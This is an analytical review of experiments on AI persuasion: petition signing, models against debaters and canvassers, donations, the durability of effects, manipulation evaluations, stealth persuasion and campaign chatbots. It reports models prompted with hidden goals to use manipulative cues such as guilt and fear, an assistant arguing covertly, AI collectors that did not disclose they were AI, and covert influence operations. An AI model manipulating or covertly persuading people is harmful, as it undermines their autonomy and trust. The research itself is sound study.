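Two of these techniques changed considerably when they were adapted from people to models. Lumen Learning's *Attitudes and Persuasion*, a textbook page, describes the original foot-in-the-door study by Freedman and Fraser (1966). People who had agreed to put a small sign in their yard, or to sign a petition, were more likely to agree later to a large sign. Signing a petition was a small favour in that study, but here it was the large one, and the earlier steps involved only words.

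Planning changed even more, because an if-then plan is meant to help people remember an intention and carry it out days later, while these participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended. If a planning conversation produced signatures, it probably worked some other way, perhaps because discussing how to sign made signing seem already decided.

### How the techniques compared

All eight strategies raised the signing rate. The combined strategy did best, at 23.7 percentage points above the control group, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Issue information did worst, at 16.2. The overall average implies that the remaining four averaged about 19 points.

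With about 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between any two strategies has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points. The combined strategy clearly beat issue information, but its 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be due to chance. If all eight strategies had been equally good, the best would typically have beaten the worst by about 4 points through sampling error alone. The actual gap was 7.5 points, and the researchers' test for any difference among the eight was significant (p = 0.002). Some strategies are therefore better than others, but the true gaps are probably smaller than the published ones.

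The researchers write in their abstract that all eight strategies outperformed the best strategy for changing attitudes. That can't be literally true, because the best strategy for changing attitudes, issue information, is one of the eight. The other seven together averaged 4 points more than issue information, a real but modest advantage.

The combined strategy succeeded here, whereas in the 2025 comparison, models free to choose among strategies did worse than models told to stick to information. Newer models may be better at choosing. A poor choice may also matter less here, because most strategies were about equally good at getting people to sign, while one strategy was well ahead of the others at changing attitudes.

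The second experiment had no basic prompt, so it cannot show whether any technique adds to a plain instruction to get a signature. Much of the effect may come from discussing the petition with a model for several minutes, which happened with every technique, while the control group discussed something else.

The "be a voter" effect disappeared when Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment, yet a model using identity labelling significantly increased petition signing. The results are compatible because Gerber and colleagues tested only what the label added, whereas the petition experiment compared a whole persuasive conversation with a chat about something else. Identity labelling has therefore transferred in the weak sense that a model using it gets people to act, but it remains just as doubtful whether the label itself has any effect.

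### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (r = 0.05). Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each rests on few conditions. The standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong link between attitudes and action remains possible. Correlations are also harder to detect when effects vary little. If every strategy were equally good at getting signatures, the small measured differences would be noise and would not correlate with anything.

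The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, issue information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. The effects on signing were nearly equal, at about 12 points for issue information and 13 for the random prompts. In the second experiment, where the alternatives were techniques designed to get people to act, issue information was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes but came last for signing.

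The more participants said they had learned from a strategy, the more it changed their attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between these ratings and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. These results also support the claim density explanation for attitudes and suggest that it does not extend to action.

The researchers explain the split with political scientists' distinction between persuasion, which wins over people who disagree or are undecided, and mobilisation, which gets existing supporters to act. Suppose half of a group already supports a petition. A conversation that gets four in ten of those supporters to sign gains 20 signatures per 100 people without changing anyone's mind. A conversation that makes the doubters slightly less doubtful raises average support but may gain no signatures.

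The data fit this account. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on action among those who had. A robustness check suggests that the pattern does not arise only because supporters' attitudes were already near the top of the scale. However, the analysis was exploratory, and supporters differ from other people in more than their opinion of one petition. In a human parallel, the abortion-rights canvass in New England greatly increased interest in taking action but gave weaker evidence of a change in policy views.

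### What participants said they felt

After the conversation in the second experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced each of the seven mechanisms the techniques are meant to activate. These include feeling moved, having a concrete plan and expecting to regret doing nothing. With each single strategy, participants generally rated highest the mechanism it was designed to produce.

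This is useful evidence that the models followed their instructions. A general feeling of having been convinced would raise all seven ratings together, but the planning prompt mainly raised ratings for planning. The models must therefore have done something noticeably different under each prompt. The ratings can't show how well the models did it or whether they completed every step.

The results for the combined strategy are harder to interpret. It raised the ratings for nearly every mechanism, which the researchers take as a sign that the model was using several techniques in one conversation. But it also produced the most signatures, and people who have just signed may remember the conversation as more moving and informative.

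A later experiment gives a reason to take this second possibility seriously. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a model instructed to use one technique, impact information, raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Donors and non-donors answered the same seven sets of questions, and on average rated the model above the canvassers on all of them. The gap was largest for planning (15.0 points), followed by commitment escalation (12.6), with impact information only third (10.3). The model may have used planning and commitment escalation without being told to, since both come naturally when asking for a donation. The researchers warn that the ratings capture how people perceived their partner, and may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

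### A different ranking for each outcome

Whether a technique comes out ahead therefore depends on what researchers measure as well as what they compare it with. Someone choosing a strategy from the attitude experiments would pick information, and would then get fewer signatures than with any of the other seven strategies. Likewise, deep canvassing did poorly in 2025 when researchers measured agreement with policies, but no experiment here tested whether a model using it would get supporters to act.

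The choice of technique also seems to matter less for action than for attitudes. The best strategy produced about one and a half times as many extra signatures as the worst, while the effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Some of that contrast comes from the selection of strategies. Most of the eight are designed to turn intentions into action, so it is unsurprising that several barely changed attitudes.

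Neither experiment included human persuaders, so neither tested whether models are as persuasive as people. The researchers reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found their own effects comparable to those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing, and in many cases larger. But those experiments varied widely in setting and method, and someone being paid to sit at a computer can sign more easily than someone stopped in the street.

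### Cheap actions and paid attention

The actions in these experiments were easy. Signing meant filling in a short form, and people donated from small sums that the study had given them. The researchers say that future work should test harder behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. The techniques might well differ more in their effects on such behaviour. A plan helps more when people must book an appointment and turn up a week later, and a pledge made to a model might have little effect by then.

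Participants were also paid to have the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Reaching people also costs money, which removes much of the cost advantage of using a language model. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods.

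This problem may affect mobilisation less than persuasion. The people most likely to act after a conversation already support the cause, and a campaign often has their email addresses. They are probably also more willing than opponents to open a chat about the cause, though an experiment that pays everyone to take part cannot measure that.

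## Contests between models and skilled human persuaders

The petition experiments compared strategies but included no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments in which models and people tried to persuade participants from the same pool. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the comparison of eight prompts, also led this study. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders in the experiments.

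### The persuaders and the rules

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text. Their partner was either a person or a model, and they did not know which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political subject. Conversations could run from two to ten turns, and the median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

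The human persuaders came from five groups:

- Random laypeople: ordinary members of Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.
- Selected laypeople: winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters: 56 competitive debaters, some from world championships. Each first had about five practice conversations.
- Coached elite debaters: 43 debaters who came back after using a coaching tool. With it they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.
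- Professional canvassers: 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

The researchers also offered £1,000 bonuses and let experts choose their issues. Their test was harder for a model than the one by Chen and colleagues, in which models increased support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign advertisement increased it by 13.5. The advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns.

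The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them received the information prompt that did best in 2025, while the people argued however they liked. The contest therefore can't show how well either side would have done with deep canvassing.

### How far ahead the models were

In the first two experiments, the models raised agreement by 13.9 points relative to the neutral chat. Elite debaters did 6.0 points worse, so they raised it by roughly 8 points. In the third experiment, canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points, and the models beat them by 5.9 (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 7.5). Despite their long experience, the canvassers had no visible advantage over the debaters.

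No individual reliably beat the models, and picking the best persuaders would not have closed the gap, because people within each group differed little. The researchers estimate that persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so someone two standard deviations above the average would be only about 1.4 points more persuasive.

Dropout probably doesn't explain the models' lead either. Between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of participants left before the final questions. In the first two experiments, slightly more left when their partner was human, but the models stayed ahead even under the worst-case assumption about who had left.

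### Holding models to human length and speed

Models write much more than people in the same number of turns. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some models to roughly as much text as the debaters wrote. The last column of the table shows how far each persuader fell short of models without limits.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Difference from unlimited models (pp) |
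|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Models with limits | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Models without limits | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

Slowing the models down was simple, because the software could hold back each reply. Limiting their length was harder, since models that were told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

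new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose a model is halfway through and has averaged 60 words instead of the debaters' 51. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its overall average back to 51. The method matches only average length, so individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

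With these limits, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The models' lead over the best-prepared people therefore seems to come from how much and how fast they write. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

It is less clear how much coaching helped. The debaters' deficit fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the two figures come from different experiments, and the 43 debaters who returned may have been better or more motivated than those who didn't.

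The rules of the contest also slowed people down. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more than 54 words at a time.

### Claim density among people

The limits cut fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings suggest that the main loss was information. On 0–100 scales, ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 and of enjoyment by 6.4.

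In this study, claim density predicted which people were most persuasive, as it had predicted which prompts worked best in the 2025 comparison. The researchers compared 13 conditions, each either a group of human persuaders or a version of a model. The average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and the figure was the same among the human groups alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, people and models did not differ significantly in persuasive effect.

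The human figure comes from only four groups of people, who took part in the first two experiments. If each group counts as one point, unrelated numbers would fit this well about 6 per cent of the time. Skilled persuaders may also make more claims because they know more, and their skill may help them persuade in other ways.

Extra claims also seem to be worth less as they accumulate. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have cost the models 7.5 points, but they lost only 4.2. The new analysis uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally. If the lost claims explain the whole drop, each doubling is worth

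4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

On that scale, going from 3 claims to 6 helps as much as going from 20 to 40.

Accuracy seemed to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (R² = 0.75), so false claims apparently helped too.

The researchers offer three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people better. Each claim may add a little, a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. If persuasion depends on finding the right argument, a persuader who listens well should find it with fewer claims. The human conversations give no sign of this, since the 71 per cent that relied on stories, values or listening persuaded no better than the rest and trailed the models by 6.0 points.

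These results make it more plausible that deep canvassing loses its lead with models because a model could persuade more by using the same turns to argue. A model without limits gives up almost 300 words of argument for each message it spends listening, compared with about 55 for a person. Researchers could test this by giving models the deep canvassing prompt and the information prompt, each with and without the limits. If this explanation is right, deep canvassing should trail the information prompt by less when the models have to write like people.

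### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, so the canvassers knew the cause well. The model used the impact-information strategy from the petition experiments.

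Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per participant and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is fairly precise (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 18.1). The researchers' statement that the model was more than three times as effective is less precise, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The model got 6.0 percentage points more people to give something, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

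Claim density may not explain this result, since giving people information about the issue was the least effective strategy for getting signatures in the petition experiments. When the model asked for donations, the researchers did not limit it to the length and speed of human messages, so they cannot tell whether writing more and faster explains its lead.

These canvassers were also asking for much less than they usually do. The firm's past donors had each given about £36.50 of their own money, while these participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received.

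### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. The table shows each effect relative to the neutral chat, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals for the later effects.

| Persuader | Immediately | After 5 to 10 months | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
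| People | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The models' effect was still detectable when the human persuaders' was not, but this doesn't prove that a change of opinion lasts longer when a model produces it. The interval for human persuaders extends to 1.9 points, which would be 26 per cent of their initial effect, so both effects may have faded at the same rate from different starting points. But the models' effects showed no sign of fading faster, as they might have if long, rapid messages had worked by leaving people no time to think of objections.

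Most of the fading probably happens early. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If 40 per cent survived each month, only about 1 per cent would be left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), far less than the 14 per cent that remained here. The two studies used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough.

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the models' remaining effect of 1.9 points is d ≈ 0.08, similar to the lasting effects of deep canvassing. The topics and listeners differed too much to conclude that models and canvassers are equally persuasive. But the similarity suggests that much of the apparent gap between online models and doorstep canvassers comes from when people were surveyed.

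The effects on donations were even less durable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus to divide. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave, and the difference between the two was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0).

### Contests with closer results

A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, described in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), found that models were about as persuasive as people on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the persuader held a conversation or sent one message.

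In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Their partner, a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

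Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5 per cent of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9 per cent when it was a person. Claude's lead was larger when the partner argued for a wrong answer (45.7 against 35.4 per cent) than for a right one (88.6 against 85.1), partly because most people got the right answer without help. DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead when Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

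Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point per question, which leaves roughly 4 points by the tenth. Compliance fell mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. A similar experience with a human partner made almost no difference. People have little chance to learn this distrust in a single conversation about a policy, so results from one conversation may overstate how well a model would do over many.

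Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better partly because it expressed more conviction, using words such as "completely" and "totally". The later contest with experts does not support this, because models used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce the models' lead. The amount of text may also explain Claude's advantage, since it wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote 14. But DeepSeek wrote 51 and had no clear overall advantage, so writing more is not enough by itself.

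Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, gave everyone the same arguments to remove the models' advantage in information. The participants were Americans who either supported or opposed reducing immigration. Some chatted with GPT-4o, some chatted with a participant from the other side who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, and others only read the arguments. The aim was always to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale.

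All three methods reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. People enjoyed talking with the model most and felt it addressed their concerns best, but neither rating predicted whether they changed their opinion once Walter accounted for learning and trust. A page of text with the same arguments did just as well, which fits the view that a model's advantage lies in the information it supplies.

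The experiment is too weak to establish that the three methods are equal. Each group had fewer than 300 people, and the change after a human conversation was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.143). The experiment also had no untreated group. Some movement towards the midpoint was likely without any persuasion, because some people give a different answer when asked twice and everyone who started at the midpoint was excluded.

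One of Walter's findings conflicts with the claim density explanation. In conversations with the model, each additional argument was associated with slightly less movement towards the middle. This may be because a model keeps adding arguments when a person won't change their mind.

### Testing people in the model's medium

The expert contest is weaker evidence about deep canvassing than its use of canvassers suggests. The researchers chose canvassers partly because of Broockman and Kalla's field experiments, where canvassers had prepared for a particular conversation built around stories. The canvassers in the contest worked for a fundraising firm and did not follow a deep canvassing protocol. They also had to type to strangers instead of talking to them at the door.

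Text also gives a model a speed advantage that it would mostly lose in speech. The debaters wrote 54 words every 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150. A model would need about two minutes to speak its average message of 294 words, and the listener would probably interrupt. A spoken contest would therefore bring both sides closer to the same pace, somewhat as the limits in the second experiment did.

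Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied debt collection by telephone, a medium that people are used to. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones at getting borrowers who had missed a payment to repay. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

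Those calls took place in early 2024 at the latest, so current models might do better. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the opposite result in two field experiments with a loan-collection firm. AI agents that did not disclose that they were AI collected 49 to 94 per cent more than human staff, provided they displayed emotion that suited the situation. Getting someone to pay a debt is very different from changing their view of a group of people, so neither result shows conclusively how well a model would canvass.

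As in the petition experiments, participants were also paid, so persuaders did not have to work to get a conversation started. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) accounted for the cost of reaching voters and found traditional campaign methods much easier to scale up than chatbots. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks models probably do not yet beat professionals outside the lab, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of large-scale persuasion by AI in the real world.

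A fairer test of deep canvassing would use the telephone, where Kalla and Broockman found that trained people could still change attitudes. Trained canvassers and a speaking model could call voters from the same list and follow the same protocol, and a separate survey could measure the voters' attitudes weeks later. The results for both sides would then include the people who hung up.

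## What the record says about forecasting models' social abilities

Evidence from human persuaders predicted only some of what models can do socially. It correctly suggested that a ten-minute conversation could shift opinions on divisive topics. But a forecaster who relied on it in 2024 would have expected models to do best with stories, listening and arguments fitted to the listener. It gave no sign of the most important result, that models would beat champion debaters by making about 37 factual claims in a single conversation.

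### Training compute, post-training and personalisation

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues made the most systematic attempt at a forecast. They compared 17 models whose training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, differed by a factor of more than 10,000. They also compared kinds of post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds to people. The table shows how much each change added to the effect of a conversation.

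| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, developers' own chat models | 0.63 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training. To gain as much from size alone, a developer would need about 160 times the compute:

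10^(3.50 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 160

Size predicts persuasiveness even less well among the strongest models. Among models that companies had post-trained differently, the estimated gain in persuasion from ten times the compute was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, though both are thought to be much larger. The clear trend comes from open (publicly downloadable) models that the researchers had all post-trained in the same way.

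The researchers trained the reward model, which scores draft replies, on 56,283 earlier conversations. It raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A forecast based on model size would therefore underestimate a small model adapted for persuasion. The companies' own models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too similar to give the reward model much choice.

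Personalisation had caused more public worry than most of these changes, but it had little effect. The researchers tried giving models the person's opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that included such details, and using the details to score drafts. No method added more than 1 point. Fitting an argument to the listener may still help, because even a model without a profile can respond to what the person types. The experiments measured only what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal.

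### How the 2025 forecasts held up

Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that models could overtake elite human persuaders because they can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. The contests with debaters and canvassers confirmed this within about a year. The forecast was right because it was based on what made models persuasive. Judging models by how well they used human techniques would have led to the opposite forecast.

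The same researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. Models moved it by 13.9 points in the first two experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o had already reached about 15.5 points with the information prompt in 2025, so there is no sign of a jump between the two studies. But the comparison is loose, because the later study used ten positions that debaters had chosen and the earlier one used hundreds. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the later study, which suggests that newer models are still improving.

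Comparisons between models and political advertising became outdated faster. In May 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reported that two Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, and warned that this could change as models improved. In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement on immigration.

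### Mistaking a failed technique for a weak ability

A test of one method can give only a lower limit on a persuader's ability, because that ability depends on the best method available. Deep canvassing's loss to a basic prompt therefore doesn't show that models have weak social abilities. The table shows how the estimate for the 2025 models rises as the test allows more methods.

| What the test allows | Estimated effect (pp) |
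|---|---|
| Deep canvassing only | 6.8 |
| The best of deep canvassing, moral reframing, storytelling and norms | 8.4 |
| The same four techniques and information | 10.6 |
| The best combination of model, prompt and training | 15.9 |

The final rise came from better models as well as the method. Even so, a forecaster who tested only the four psychological techniques would have underestimated these models by at least 2 points.

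Lists of influence techniques come from research on how people influence each other. The lists include citing evidence, but studies of people could not have shown how well that works when messages are as fast and long as a model's. Models may also have methods that people cannot use. For example, a model can write 20 replies to the same remark and send only the one that a reward model scores highest.

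A test of ability should therefore let the model search for a good method. Telling it to choose freely is not enough. Models given that choice did best in the petition experiments but did worse than the information prompt in 2025. Evaluators could instead try many methods, keep the most successful, and test it again on new people, because the best result in a large comparison is usually partly luck. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing the best combination in one part of their data and estimating its effect in another. Their reward model only compared drafts written with the same strategy prompt, and they expect a search across prompts to do better.

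Canvassing methods may also have more potential with models than the 2025 ranking suggests. In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the researchers based their prompts largely on training materials from earlier canvassing experiments. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to listen actively, acknowledge emotions and build rapport through vulnerability. The conversations raised support for helping unauthorised immigrants with college costs by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. A three-minute video of a teacher talking about students he had known raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human made no significant difference. The researchers didn't test a plain instruction to persuade, which might have worked better.

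### Testing models for manipulation

Developers also test whether models manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

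Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either chatted with the model or read cards that favoured one side. In the chats, the model always had a hidden goal. One prompt told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, while the other didn't mention them and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving part of a bonus to what they believed was a campaign group.

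In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue with the first prompt and 8.8 per cent with the second. Yet the first prompt was no better at changing people's beliefs or getting them to act on the policy. It did better on some measures of belief in the other two subjects. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, and maligning other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because a person is resisting.

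Akbulut and colleagues considered whether the number of manipulative cues a model uses could predict, before release, how it would affect people. Their results make that unlikely. Counting cues, like testing a list of human techniques, measures how often a model uses recognised methods but not how well it persuades.

The model influenced investment choices most and supplement choices least, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. The difference between topics may come partly from the comparison group, because the supplement cards, which the researchers presented as reviews, were unusually persuasive. Still, a developer that tests only political persuasion in one country would learn little about financial advice in another.

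Testing models on simulated people is cheaper than testing them on real participants, but it makes forecasts less reliable. In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models tried to sway a voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini, and nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. A high score on this test may only mean that o4-mini is easy to persuade. Models can also behave differently with simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in those conversations than in ones with real participants.

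### Persuasion in developers' safety assessments

Google assesses the risk of harmful manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its strongest models. It published some of the Gemini 3 Pro results in a November 2025 report under that framework, and Akbulut and colleagues later published the other results and the methods.

Earlier assessments by other developers show why the choice of measure matters. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for political persuasion. According to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, OpenAI based that rating mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, which rarely matches how much messages change opinions. Anthropic's 2024 test measured people's opinions before and after they read an argument, though the same paper found other parts of the test's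 design unclear.

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues also count failed attempts, partly because before release a developer can observe a model's behaviour but not harm that hasn't happened yet.

### Mistaking a paid chat for influence

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model that persuades people in a paid chat will have the same influence in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Participants first used a custom-built assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.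 The others kept the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of stealthy persuasion shifted attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the stealthy persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation. The researchers paid people to use the assistant at least ten times a week but let them choose what to talk about. Forty per cent of the people with the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through.

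This lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. If people who never met the subject did not change, the average effect on the rest was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

That is still only about one-sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants had little exposure, because the assistant could bring up basic income at most once per session and did so in only two or three conversations per person on average. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards. If 40 per cent of it remained after a month, as with GPT-4o in 2025, it would fall to 0.14, still four times the stealth effect.

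Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive models pose to democracy. Their conclusion is convincing when an assistant slips in arguments on a subject its users seldom raise, but less so when people ask a model how they should vote, because they start the persuasive conversation themselves.

### The cost of starting a conversation

Exposure matters just as much when a campaign persuades openly. A campaign's total effect is a product of three numbers:

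opinions changed = people contacted × share who converse × effect per conversation

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, however much they use AI.

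*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. An advertisement on Meta's platforms offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. An advertisement without payment cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. Recruiting people through Prolific cost $2.39.

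In the immigration experiment, about 5 percentage points of the effect remained after five weeks. At that rate, a campaign needs about 20 conversations to persuade one voter, which would cost about $74 through Meta at $3.68 per conversation, or $48 through Prolific at $2.39. The researchers estimated $100 for ordinary video advertising.

That apparent advantage for chatbots depends on uneven assumptions. The researchers assumed that chatbots would keep their full survey effect in the real world and that video advertisements would keep 1 per cent of theirs, the lowest estimate among 12 experts. The experts' median estimate was 14 per cent, which would bring the cost of video advertising down to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots would then be much more expensive than advertisements, even if they kept their full effect. Prolific also has only about 110,000 active users in the United States,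 so talking with all of them would persuade about 5,500 people.

### Campaigns that already use chatbots

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of American campaigns used AI to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to help people feel listened to. A Republican strategist told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

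Few of these texts lead to a conversation. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a group that texted more than 1.1 million voters to help a liberal judge. Just over 10,000 replied, or 0.9 per cent, about the same share as in the paid Meta test. Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told Javaid that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to texts. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both figures could be right if voters get several texts each, or if the company doesn't count every short reply as a conversation. All these numbers come from organisations that run or sell the service, and none measures changed votes.

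If each of the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had the lasting 5-point effect of the immigration experiment, together they would have won about 500 votes. A model twice as persuasive would have won 500 more, while getting one voter in ten to reply would have won about 5,000 more. The judge won easily, so the election result isn't evidence that the texts helped.

Other groups try to use models covertly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such reports are evidence that people attempt covert influence, but they can't establish how many opinions it changes.

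### Observations that would change the forecast

If the models' main advantage is speed and volume, they should at best tie with coached debaters in voice or video debates, as they did in writing under human limits. A clear win would mean that they have some other advantage, and forecasts for settings such as telephone canvassing should then rise.

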